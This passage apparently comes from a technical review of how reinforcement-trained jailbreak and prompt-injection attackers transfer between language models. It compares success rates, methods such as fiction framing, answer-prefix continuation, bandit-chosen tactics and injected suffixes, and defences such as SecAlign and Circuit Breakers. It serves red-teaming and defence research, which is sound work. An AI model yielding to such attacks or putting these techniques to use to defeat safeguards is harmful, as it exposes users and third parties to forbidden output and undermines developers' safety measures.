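Plain requests already succeeded 20.0% of the time against the defended model and 0.4% against the original. This 19.6-point difference is about 70% of the 27.7-point gap between the models under the trained attack. With the attack prompt as the baseline, the share is only about a quarter. Either way, the defended model had become more willing to carry out forbidden requests even without a learned attack. This supports the idea that something weakened its refusals, but it is weaker evidence that the defence created a vulnerability that Slingshot in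 particular exploits.

The test also left the defence mostly unused, because Meta-SecAlign is designed for developers to put untrusted text in a separate input channel, but Slingshot spoke as the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. The training method in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) suggests why the defended model might even become more obedient. Each training example pairs a user's request with a document containing an injected instruction. The undefended model writes an answer to each, and training makes the answer to the user's request more likely and the other less likely. The developers used the model's own answers to limit unrelated changes, but in every example the preferred answer does what the user asked.

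To test whether the defence itself was responsible, someone could give Llama 3.1 8B the same amount of further training on ordinary requests, without injections. If the resulting model complied as often as the defended model, the cause would be further training in general. The idea that defences backfire is only a hypothesis, because it rests on a single defended model.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

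The highest transfer rates come from *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study that trains both attackers and defenders with AdvGRPO, an adaptation of GRPO. In the experiments described here, the targets stay fixed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to write jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, first as single messages and then as conversations in which the attacker reads each reply before writing again. Conversations had up to three attacker messages in training and up to five in testing.

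The reward combined two main scores. One measured whether the target's answer was relevant and either harmful or detailed, and the other measured whether the attacker's message kept to its goal and was coherent. GPT-4.1 was both the target and the judge during training, but a separate classifier judged the final tests.

The test requests came from two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The attacker had trained on other AdvBench requests, so the HarmBench requests were less like its training data. The table also includes a Qwen2.5-14B attacker from *SEMA* (2026), which plans its whole conversation without seeing any replies. Each cell gives the ASR on AdvBench, then on HarmBench.

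| Target | AdvGRPO, single message | AdvGRPO, conversation | SEMA, planned conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (AdvGRPO's source) | 79.1% / 79.5% | 90.0% / 91.0% | 92.5% / 84.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 77.5% / 67.5% | 90.8% / 82.0% | 93.3% / 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% / 61.0% | 92.5% / 88.5% | 90.8% / 79.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.1% / 68.5% | 88.3% / 86.0% | 96.6% / 75.5% |

On HarmBench, the single-message attacker scored about 14 points lower on average against the unseen targets than against GPT-4.1, and the conversational attacker scored about 5 points lower. A smaller attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, also did better in conversation than with single messages on five of the six combinations of target and collection. The exception was AdvBench on Phi-4-mini, where both forms of attack reached about 80%.

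The Microsoft team attributes its attacker's advantage over SEMA on HarmBench to its ability to adapt to replies. That seems plausible for unfamiliar requests, but reading replies can't be necessary for transfer, since SEMA does at least as well on AdvBench for two of the three unseen targets. (SEMA had its own training target. If that was one of these three, its result there isn't transfer.)

Extra chances may explain more, because an attacker that sends up to five messages can recover from a refusal and a single-message attacker can't. On HarmBench, at least one of two independent single messages would succeed against Phi-4-mini, Llama and Gemma about 89%, 85% and 90% of the time, which is close to or above the rates for whole conversations. These figures are too high, because some requests are harder than others and real attempts therefore aren't independent. Even so, a fair test would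 give both attackers the same number of messages.

Other work on conversational attacks gives some support to both explanations. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods that use prompting without training an attacker. Cutting the limit from 50 exchanges to 10 and removing restarts lowered one method's ASR against GPT-5 from 56.6% to 31.8%, while another's stayed at about 24%, so the budget matters much more for some methods than for others. With equal budgets, and success counted only when all three judges agreed, the two methods that write each message after reading the last reply did best on all four targets, which favours adaptation. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that conversations also beat single messages when each gets one attempt, but one attempt at a conversation includes several messages, so this comparison doesn't remove the advantage of extra chances.

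Conversation didn't help Slingshot much on its source model, perhaps because its goal was one immediate action, whereas a jailbreak can build up a long answer in pieces. Nellessen and Kachman tested transfer only with single messages, so an attacker that could see GPT-5 Nano's refusals might have changed its approach.

### What training added

The Microsoft study gives no results for the untrained attacker against its three smaller, unseen targets, so we can't calculate the transfer gain. Against GPT-4.1, the untrained 14B attacker already succeeded about 60% of the time in conversation, but only 23% to 33% of the time with a single message. Training added about 31 points in conversation and 47 to 56 points for single messages. If the untrained attacker did as well against the three unseen targets as it did against GPT-4.1, the conversational attacker's transfer gain would be roughly 20 to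 35 points, and much of its 82% to 93% success rate would come from the conversational format.

We can estimate the gain better for another attacker in the study, Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it writes. Before training, it succeeded against GPT-4.1 at most 0.5% of the time, mainly because it refused to write attacks. It would presumably have refused for any target, so its ASR on the unseen models before training should also have been near zero. After training, its ASR on them was 49.5% to 75.0%, and nearly all of that should count as transfer gain, though part of what it learned was to stop refusing.

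Being willing to attack isn't enough to make a model a better attacker, at least at this size. The team also tried models whose refusals had been removed by other methods. One of these, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, succeeded 52.5% to 55.0% of the time in conversation, slightly less often than the ordinary untrained model. So the trained 14B attacker had learned something about how to attack.

The single-message attacker seems to have learned one main approach, and by the end of training it almost always presented its request as part of a thriller or crime novel. It still succeeded 61% to 78% of the time on unseen models, although such mode collapse should make transfer fragile. A narrow attacker can transfer well if its one approach exploits a weakness that many models share. Slingshot's commands also worked on several models, but two others refused them almost every time. The team tried to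 restore variety by rewarding less predictable wording. This lowered the ASR on GPT-4.1 from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the attacks still relied on similar fictional or professional scenarios. That comparison used only GPT-4.1, so we don't know whether the extra variety would have helped on other models.

### Atoxia and GPT-4o

*Atoxia* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims strong transfer from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its attacker starts from the harmful answer it is meant to elicit, then writes a matching question and the opening words of a reply for the target to continue. The reward is the log of the probability that the source model, which the attacker is trained against, then gives that answer. Calculating this requires access to the source model's probabilities, but the trained attacker can also be used on closed models.

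After training against Llama 2 7B, the attacker Atoxia succeeded against GPT-4o on 25.0% of AdvBench requests with one attempt and 61.5% with ten, as judged by a language model. After training against Llama 3 8B, its rates were 13.5% and 54.8%. An earlier attacker, AdvPrompter, reached 3.8% and 14.4% after training against Llama 2. If every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, Atoxia's one-attempt rates would rise to 41.4% for the Llama 2 version and 38.5% for the Llama 3 version.

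These results show that the attacks work on GPT-4o, but not that training made them work. Du and colleagues give no untrained result for GPT-4o. They do compare trained and untrained attackers on the source models, and there training made little difference on AdvBench:

| Source model | Untrained, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Untrained, 10 attempts | Trained, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
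| Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 12.5% | 42.3% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.5% | 20.2% | 69.2% | 68.3% |

The attacker trained on Llama 2 did better against GPT-4o than against Llama 2 itself, which suggests that training did not mainly teach it Llama 2's weaknesses. More likely, supplying the start of an answer is effective on its own, and GPT-4o was more vulnerable to it than Llama 2. Du and colleagues note that the untrained attacker often succeeds, and they credit the design of the attack. Training helped more on a second set of requests, where it raised the one-attempt success rate against Llama 3 from 17.0% to 41.5%. Du and colleagues didn't test that set on GPT-4o.

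### Easy targets and good transfer

With only one source model, an easy target looks the same as good transfer. Suppose we write the ASR on target t of an attacker trained on source s as

A(s, t) = k(s) + e(t) + m(s, t)

where k is how strong attackers from that source are in general, e is how easily the target falls to trained attackers in general, and m is how well the two match. Only m concerns a special relationship between the models. A study with one source gives a single number for each target, so e and m always appear added together, and no amount of extra testing on more targets will separate them.

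Using the transfer gain instead of the ASR only partly solves this. DeepSeek's gain of about 32 points over the plain prompt could mean that DeepSeek shares a specific weakness with Qwen2.5-32B, or that it is vulnerable to almost any trained attacker. In the second case, an attacker trained on Llama would have done about as well.

Chance in training may also have affected the transfer results. Nellessen and Kachman found that separate training runs produced different variants of the same commanding style, but they report transfer results for only one attacker per target. Another run might have produced a variant that GPT-5 Nano detects less easily. No one trained an attacker directly on GPT-5 Nano either, so we can't tell whether its 0.3% reflects robustness.

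## Comparing attackers trained on different models

With a second source model, it becomes possible to tell an easy target from a good match. Suppose researchers train one attacker on model 1 and another on model 2, then run both attackers on both models. With A(s, t) again standing for the ASR on target t of an attacker trained on source s, take

H = ½ [A(1, 1) + A(2, 2) − A(1, 2) − A(2, 1)]

H is the home advantage, the average number of percentage points an attacker gains by facing the model it trained on. Each source and each target appears in its formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the general strength of the attackers and weakness of the targets cancel out, leaving only the effect of matching source and target. If H is close to zero, the attackers learned things that work about equally well on both models. If it is large, much of what each attacker learned applies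 only to its own source.

Testing every attacker against every target gives one such comparison for each pair of models. The calculation becomes unreliable when success rates are near 0% or 100%. For example, if almost every attack succeeds against a target, an attacker well suited to it can't score much higher than the others.

### Swapping two bandits

Zymet and colleagues report the smallest grid. Their method, Adaptive Instruction Composition, uses a bandit to choose instructions for a fixed attacker. They trained bandits for 10,000 trials on Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, then ran each on the other model for 5,000 trials without further training. A "subtle" bandit explored widely, while an "aggressive" one concentrated on what had already worked. The table compares both with an untrained baseline that chooses instructions at random.

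| Bandit and target | Random choice | Trained on Mistral-7B | Trained on Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle, against Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 31.2% |
| Subtle, against Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Aggressive, against Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| Aggressive, against Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |

The advantage of training on the target model, rather than a different one, is about 1 point for the subtle bandits and 10 points for the aggressive ones. All four transferred bandits beat random choice, by 6 to 30 points, so some of what they learned carried over.

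Moving from Llama to Mistral, the subtle bandit has a retention of 86% and the aggressive one 98%. Moving from Mistral to Llama, the subtle bandit has a retention of 119%, as mentioned earlier, but the aggressive one has only 56%.

All four percentages are probably too high because their denominators, like that of the 119%, include trials from when the bandits were still learning. This also makes the home advantage look smaller than it is. Running each trained bandit for another 5,000 trials on its own source model would give a fair denominator. The 98% also doesn't isolate the effect of the source model, because the setting that controls exploration was ten times lower for the aggressive bandit trained on Llama than for the one trained on Mistral.

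Zymet and colleagues suggest that training on an easier model may help find weaknesses in a harder one. They point out that the aggressive bandit moved from Mistral to Llama succeeded 2.89 times as often as random choice, compared with 2.20 times for the move from Llama to Mistral. But the same gain in percentage points produces a larger ratio when the starting rate is lower, as it is on Llama. In percentage points, the gain was about 17 for the move to Llama and 30 for the move to Mistral. The aggressive bandit trained on Llama, the harder model, did nearly as well on Mistral as the one trained on Mistral, and much better on Llama. Among the subtle bandits, the one trained on Mistral did better on both models, possibly because a bandit that keeps exploring learns slowly when only one attempt in eleven succeeds, as on Llama. Two models and two settings are too few to show whether it is better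 to train on a harder or an easier model.

### What a bandit can learn

The bandit works from only ten numbers for the harmful request in each instruction and ten for each jailbreak tactic. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the bandit can learn which kinds of request or tactic tend to work, but not which particular wordings do. It also can't invent a tactic outside the collection of 13,311 it draws from. The researchers blocked each combination from further use once it had succeeded, so the bandit couldn't score well by repeating a few successes. These limits make it hard to overfit to a quirk of one model, so we should expect a bandit to transfer better than an attacker that learns exact phrasing.

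The bandit also chooses the request, so it can raise its ASR by choosing requests the target is more likely to fulfil. The aggressive bandits appear to have done this, since the requests in their successful attacks were more alike than those found by random choice, with an average similarity of about 0.24 compared with 0.15 to 0.17. Their tactics stayed varied, with about 480 different ones in every 500 successes against Mistral. Zymet and colleagues conclude that the models are defended more against certain kinds of request than against certain kinds of tactic. Much of what transferred may therefore be knowledge of which topics are weakly defended in both models. That knowledge helps a developer find neglected topics, but it is less useful for testing a fixed list of forbidden requests.

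In another test, the bandit chose only the tactic for each of 400 fixed requests from HarmBench. With up to 150 attempts per request, it succeeded on 100% of them against Mistral and 93.4% against Llama. An attacker with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt would reach 95% in 150 attempts, so these figures don't show how good the bandit's choices were. In the swap experiment, the bandits also chose their requests, so it doesn't show how well a preference for tactics transfers by itself.

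### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports a larger grid and introduces Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). Its attacker is LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model. This kind of model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in using the text on both sides, whereas most language models write from left to right. IHO gives the attacker a description of the harmful behaviour and 32 blanks. The attacker fills each blank with one token (a word or part of a word), and the resulting text is the attack. The researchers also trained left-to-right attackers with the same procedure and found them less effective.

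Training runs for six cycles. In each cycle, the attacker writes 15,360 attacks, about 256 for each of 60 harmful behaviours. The target answers them, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores the harm in each answer from 0 to 1. The team's human check found that some of the judge's scores were too high. For each behaviour, the procedure pairs up to about eight of the highest-scoring attacks with the lowest-scoring ones and updates the attacker with DPO. An attack must score at least 0.35 to count as a preferred example, so a behaviour adds nothing to training in that cycle if all its attacks score lower. Each cycle ends when the average score stops improving.

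The behaviours come from JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100. The researchers kept 40 out of training, with an equal number from each category. In the main tests, they made 512 attempts per behaviour.

Three of the targets had no added defence: Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Three others were Llama models that their developers had hardened in different ways:

- Circuit Breakers disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful, so its answer becomes empty or incoherent.
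- Latent adversarial training (LAT) teaches the model to stay safe while the trainer disturbs its internal representations.
- Continuous adversarial training (CAT) does the same with disturbances to the numbers that represent the input.

The researchers also added a detector to the smaller Qwen model and the Circuit Breakers model. The detector is a separate model that reads prompts and answers and replaces harmful answers with a fixed refusal.

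At a harm threshold of 0.5, attackers trained and tested on the same target succeeded on 97% to 100% of the held-out behaviours for every target. These rates are too close to 100% to distinguish the targets, so the paper also uses expected volume under the surface (EVUS), the expected success rate averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 512 and every harm threshold from 0 to 1. Suppose one attacker gets four answers that each score 0.49, and another gets one answer at 0.51 and three at zero. With a threshold of 0.5, their success rates are 0% and 100%. Their EVUS scores over four attempts are 0.49 and 0.32, which better reflects how much harm each attacker produced.

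The next table gives EVUS on the held-out behaviours when source and target are the same.

| Target | Untrained attacker | Attacker trained on this target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0.51 | 0.75 |
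| Circuit Breakers with detector | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Training added 0.12 to 0.14 on the undefended models and 0.16 to 0.25 on the defended ones. The untrained attacker used 64 blanks instead of 32, but the researchers found that using more than 32 made little difference.

### A loss in both directions

The researchers then ran every trained attacker against every target, again on held-out behaviours. Attackers did best on the model they had trained against and nearly as well on models of similar robustness. Scores fell when the source and target models differed greatly in robustness, whichever was more robust. In an earlier version of the paper, most transferred attackers scored above 0.70 on the robust targets, compared with 0.57 to 0.64 for the untrained attacker, so most kept part of what they had gained from training.

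An attacker trained on a weak model does badly against a robust one because the robust model refuses its attacks. More surprisingly, an attacker trained on a robust model also loses effectiveness against a weak one. If robust models were just harder to attack by any method, an attacker that had learned to defeat one should find a weak model easy, much as the attacker trained on a retrained robot runner also beat the original. The IHO researchers think an attacker trained on a robust model prepares for defences that the weak model doesn't have. This could happen if the attacker learns to make requests so indirect that a weaker model misses the point and gives a harmless answer. The judge would then give a low score even though the model refused nothing.

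The hardened models in this grid are all versions of Llama, and two of the three undefended ones are Qwen models. (The paper's model list gives Llama 2 7B as the base of the CAT model, although its text describes the defence as an addition to Llama 3.) Good transfer between robust models could therefore be partly due to their shared model family. If transfer depends on robustness, an attacker trained on undefended Llama 3 should do better against Qwen than against the hardened versions of Llama 3. Model family could hardly explain that result.

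Prompt injection attacks seem to lose effectiveness when transferred between models in one direction but not the other. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a clear asymmetry when attacks that worked on one model in a public competition are tried on another, and links it to the robustness of the source model. For instance, attacks that had worked on GPT-5 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Claude Opus, where they succeeded between 1% and 5% of the time. The study reused successful attacks, so the results may differ for a trained attacker that writes new ones.

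### When the target is a poor teacher

An attacker trained on a different model can outperform one trained on the target itself, so success depends on more than how well the source matches the target. This happened in the IHO experiments with GLM-5.3-Flash, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Z.ai serves online with an undisclosed detector. An attacker trained on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of behaviours, compared with 85.0% for one trained on GLM itself. Both had 128 attempts per behaviour.

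Those rates correspond to 37 and 34 successes on 40 held-out behaviours. A gap of three behaviours could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that Qwen is the better model to train an attacker on. Still, an attacker with no training on GLM did about as well as one trained on it, even though GLM's detector should have made the two models a poor match.

The researchers assume that Qwen gave a denser reward than GLM. This fits how IHO selects training examples, because when a target refuses nearly everything, few attacks reach the minimum score and many behaviours drop out of the cycle. Requests that Z.ai's service rejected counted as empty answers, which would have made successes even rarer. A direct test would be to count the usable pairs from each source, or to give the attacker trained on GLM more attempts until it had as many pairs as the one trained on Qwen.

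A second grid shows the same problem more clearly. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train prompt injection attackers. They were testing their own defence, HoS, which limits how much parts of a model attend to untrusted text. They compared it with SecAlign, the method behind Meta-SecAlign. The table shows the ASR on goals the attackers weren't trained on.

| Attacker trained on | GPT-OSS-20B | With SecAlign | With HoS | GPT-5.6 Luna |
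|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with HoS | 89% | 46% | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% | 36% |

Every attacker also trained on undefended GPT-OSS-20B, to give it something easy to learn from, so the first column doesn't measure transfer to an unseen model. In the other columns, HoS resists all four attackers, which suggests it is hard to attack. SecAlign and Luna are each far more vulnerable to the attacker that trained on that model. Their home advantage as a pair is 42 points, much larger than for the bandits. A tester who had only the attacker trained on Luna would underestimate SecAlign's weakness by 54 points.

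The attacker trained on HoS succeeded against HoS 3% of the time, while the one trained on SecAlign reached 10%. Shilov and colleagues think the attacker trained on HoS received too little reward to learn much. Its success rate during training was 3.2%, compared with 80.2% for the attacker trained on SecAlign. Retention would be over 300% here, more because the 3% in the denominator is so low than because the attack transferred well.

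This complicates the earlier check for a robustness gap, which was to train an attacker directly on the new model and see whether it also does poorly. That attacker may do poorly because it had too few successes to learn from. Shilov and colleagues also ran a different kind of attack, which uses the target's weights to search for an effective string of text. It reached a 50% success rate against HoS, although it needed about three times as much computing as against the other versions of GPT-OSS-20B. So the trained attackers' low success rates came partly from the limits of their training. A tester facing a well-defended model should try attackers trained on moderately defended models as well as one trained on the model itself, and report whichever does best.

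Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the easy model. These results give only limited support to IHO's loss in both directions:

| Attacker trained on | Llama-3.3-70B | With SecAlign | With HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with HoS | 72% | 6% | 0% |
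| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% | 0% | 0% |

Attacks transferred poorly from the weak model to the robust one. Against SecAlign, the attacker trained on the undefended model succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 82% for the attacker trained on SecAlign itself. Against the undefended model, the attacker trained on SecAlign matched the one trained on that model at 99%, though a small loss wouldn't show with rates this close to 100%. The attacker trained on HoS scored 27 points lower there, at 72%. But it must have had very little success against HoS, so it probably learned mainly from Llama 3.1 8B, and its 72% may be better evidence of transfer from a small Llama to a large one than from a robust model to a weak one.

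The attacker trained on Luna had otherwise trained only on GPT-OSS-20B, so all three Llama targets were new to it. Its success rate against the undefended one was 76%, compared with 16% for a fixed set of standard injections. That is broad transfer between developers, but the attacker never succeeded against the version with SecAlign.

### New goals as well as new targets

The best model to train an attacker against may depend on the attacker's goals. Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers against Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B or Mixtral-8x22B and tested them on the first two. They took the goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and held some out of training. Most of the held-out goals were ones that ordinary safety classifiers cover badly, such as producing output that exploits a flaw in other software.

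On goals seen in training, attackers trained on a model other than Gemma did worse against Gemma than against Qwen3-8B. This gap disappeared on unseen goals. It may have reflected a mismatch with Gemma on the seen goals, since a model that is harder to attack in general should have remained harder on the unseen ones. But the two sets were also scored differently, with a language model judging answers for the seen goals and garak's detectors looking for specific patterns in answers for the unseen ones.

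The attacker that did best in validation, on seen goals, succeeded on 85% of the test prompts for seen goals but only 29.4% of those for unseen goals. An attacker trained on Qwen3-8B reached 37.8% on unseen goals, compared with 20.9% for the untrained model. Choosing the source model by results on seen goals would therefore have improved success on unseen goals by 8.5 percentage points instead of 16.9. Success on some unseen goals also peaked early in training and then declined, while success on seen goals kept rising through three passes over the data. Longer training may have specialised the attacker to its training goals as well as to its source model.

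The 37.8% is hard to attribute to using Qwen3-8B as the source, because the attacker also started as Qwen3-8B and so began by attacking a copy of itself. The researchers also tried using the training target as the judge, which generally worked better than using Qwen3-8B. In those runs, changing the source also changed the judge, so an attacker could have done better because its rewards were more accurate. They picked the best version of each attacker by its average validation score on Qwen3-8B and Gemma, the two models used for the final tests, so even an attacker trained only on Mixtral was selected partly for its success on the models it was supposed to be new to.

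### Differences between training runs

Most cells in these grids come from a single trained attacker, so chance could affect the comparisons. Shilov and colleagues trained two attackers against the same target, and their success rates during training reached 53.6% and 87.2%. That gap of about 34 points is wider than many of the differences between sources in their tables. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for variety, some runs produced better attackers for unseen goals, but others collapsed and produced very poor ones.

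In preliminary tests of IHO, a high learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each update) made the attacks much less varied but left their EVUS almost unchanged. Two attackers could therefore score equally well on their source but perform very differently on a new model. To separate chance from the effect of the source, researchers would have to train several attackers on each source with different random seeds and measure how much their results on the same target vary. A 20-point advantage for one source is weak evidence that the source matters if two attackers trained on it differ by 30 points.

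The choice of models also limits what we can conclude from the grids. Zymet and colleagues had two sources and Padmakumar and colleagues three. Both used only open models, as did IHO apart from its test on GLM, and most of the models were small. The IHO grid has more sources, but several are the same base model with a different defence, so they aren't all independent comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna is the only closed commercial model among the sources in the tables above, and no attacker trained on another model succeeded against it more than 6% of the time. The attacker trained on Luna succeeded 36% of the time, so a tester who relied on the others would have missed most of that weakness.

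## Sending stored attacks to other models

In the grids, each trained attacker wrote new attacks for every target. Replay takes less work because it reuses stored attacks, but those attacks can fail on a second model even when the attacker does well on both. In the earlier example with three types of attack, an attacker that can identify its target does well by using type a on target 1 and type c on target 2. Its stored attacks from target 1 never work on target 2, and those from target 2 work only 10% of the time on target 1.

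Storing only successful attacks distorts the comparison further. If half of an attacker's attacks work on every model and the other half work on none, new attacks succeed 50% of the time and stored ones 100%. Suppose instead that every attack has a 20% chance of working each time it is sent, because models vary their answers. A stored attack will then succeed only 20% of the time when the tester sends it again, even to the same model. A lower success rate on a new target than on the source is therefore weak evidence that the attacks transfer poorly, unless the tester has also sent the stored attacks back to the source.

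### Nine frozen defenders

Wallace and colleagues replayed stored attacks to check whether an early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, was adapting to its targets. Runs with a single defender had often ended in mode collapse, so they trained the attacker against nine frozen models. They then sent the attacks it had found against one model to the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer well, and the researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to inspect each model and tailor its attacks.

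When stored attacks fail on other models, this counts in the attacker's favour, because it suggests that the attacker had more than one way to succeed. But an attacker that ignored its target and tried many kinds of attack could leave the same pattern, since only the attacks that happened to suit each model would be stored. Removing the attacker's trial runs would help to separate the two explanations, because its success rate should fall if it had been using them to inspect its targets. All nine models also took part in training, so the attacker may have learned what works on each of them and needed only to recognise which one it faced, which is easier than finding the weakness of a new model.

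In another test, the researchers saved attacks from GPT-Red's training run and replayed them on GPT versions that it had not trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. This looks like a robustness gap, but part of it may be specific to this attacker, because OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors to train each production model since GPT-5.2. The paper also gives the ratio but not the success rates, and a rise from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 40% to 80%.

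### Stored suffixes against a policy that writes new attacks

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) compares replay with policy transfer on the same test cases. These come from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. The attacker, a small Qwen model, adds a suffix of at most 30 tokens to a fixed instruction hidden in something the agent reads. It is trained separately on each pair of user task and injected goal, with at most 260 queries to the target model.

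Nearly all early suffixes fail, so a second model compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work. This probability is part of the reward, and its weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 during training.

To test transfer, the researchers trained suffixes on five banking cases with GPT-5-nano as the source model, then sent them unchanged to other models. They compared these suffixes with RL-Hammer, an earlier method that trains one policy on many tasks. The RL-Hammer policy trained on 114 banking tasks with the same source model, then wrote a new attack for each test case. One test used 16 banking tasks with a single injected goal, and the other used eight cases from across all four settings.

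| Target | Stored suffixes, one goal | RL-Hammer, one goal | Stored suffixes, mixed cases | RL-Hammer, mixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (source) | no figure | no figure | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |

The stored suffixes did better on every unseen target, though with a single goal only the difference on GPT-4o-mini is statistically significant.

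RL-Hammer seems to have overfitted to its banking tasks. On GPT-5-nano, it succeeded on the two banking cases and none of the other six, so the comparison doesn't show that replay generally works better than policy transfer.

The choice of tasks mattered as much as the choice of model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the suffixes succeeded 1.7% of the time in one test and 55.8% in the other. With only eight mixed cases, a few unusual ones can change the result a lot. In the test with the 55.8% success rate, the agent completed the user's own task only 6.7% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack, so a user would probably notice that something was wrong.

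We also can't tell how much the suffixes added, because Chen and colleagues did not test the fixed instruction alone on these cases. The main text describes it as a plain instruction, which succeeds alone against GPT-4o-mini 3.2% of the time on the full benchmark. The appendix instead describes a longer message that poses as the user, which succeeds 22.9% of the time. The suffixes added roughly 45 percentage points if the main text is right, or 25 if the appendix is.

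A few suffixes built around the same odd word kept recurring in training, possibly because the attacker had copied them from examples in its instructions. The most successful one worked on 70 of 949 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.4%), 53 with GPT-4o-mini (5.6%) and 2 with GPT-5-nano (0.2%). Training the attacker separately on each case raised the success rates to 58.0%, 50.4% and 11.5%, respectively. The comparison is uneven because the separate training had up to 260 queries per case, but it shows that a single stored suffix may work on only a small fraction of the cases an attacker can succeed on.

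### Storing more varied attacks

If one stored attack rarely suits a new model, a varied collection should do better. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trained an attacker for variety as well as success. Instead of favouring whichever attack earns the most, a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each attack y with a probability proportional to its reward:

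π(y) = R(y) / Z

An attack with a reward of 0.9 should then appear 1.5 times as often as one with a reward of 0.6. Z is the total reward of all possible attacks, which nobody can calculate, and earlier GFlowNet attackers became unstable while trying to estimate it. Stable-GFlowNet removes Z by comparing attacks in pairs and minimising

[ log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂)) ]²

This is zero for every pair only when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. The method also skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise, and gives no reward for gibberish.

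The attacker is not given a goal and does not see the target's replies, so its new attacks come from the same distribution as its unfiltered stored attacks. Sending those stored attacks to another model (replay) is therefore the same test as running the attacker against that model (policy transfer).

Stable-GFlowNet was trained against Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 92.6% of its 1,024 attacks on that model succeeded. The researchers grouped the successful attacks by meaning and counted 134 distinct ones. An ordinary GFlowNet reached 93.8% with only 18 distinct attacks, and PPO reached 91.7% with 3. The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and the number of distinct attacks on four unseen targets. Rainbow Teaming varies its prompts across set topics and styles without training the attacker, and Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker trained on several models.

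| Target | Untrained, shown examples | Rainbow Teaming | Jailbreak-R1 | GFlowNet | Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6% / 24 | 3.3% / 31 | 3.0% / 31 | 11.3% / 3 | 15.0% / 35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% / 30 | 3.6% / 31 | 4.7% / 46 | 32.2% / 6 | 15.0% / 52 |
| Qwen3-4B | under 1% / 4 | 2% / 15 | 2% / 16 | 3% / 3 | 18% / 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9% / 78 | 8% / 69 | 3% / 32 | 31% / 6 | 51% / 90 |

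(For the last two targets, the paper prints values such as 0.18 under a percentage heading. Two successes in 1,024 can't include 37 distinct ones, so the table treats these values as fractions.)

Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded much less often on new models, but their success rate was still about 12 to 42 points higher than the untrained attacker's. The gain in the number of distinct attacks was sometimes much smaller. On GPT-OSS-20B, the untrained attacker already found 78 distinct attacks, so training mostly made successful attacks more frequent.

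The ordinary GFlowNet did better on Llama, but its results there varied by about 32 points between runs. We would expect this from a narrow attacker, because its success depends on whether its few attacks suit the target. Stable-GFlowNet's results on Llama also varied, by 17 points, so more diverse attacks did not remove the problem. Kwon and colleagues left PPO out of this test, so we can't see how an attacker trained only for reward compares.

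### Using stored attacks to protect other models

Developers can also train a model to refuse stored attacks. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on attacks found against one small model can protect others. They periodically retrained the target, again Qwen2.5-1.5B, to refuse the attacks found so far, and restarted the attacker from its original weights. Old attacks then earned little reward, so the attacker had to look for new ones. They then trained nine models that the attacker had not been trained against, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to refuse 1,024 of the resulting attacks.

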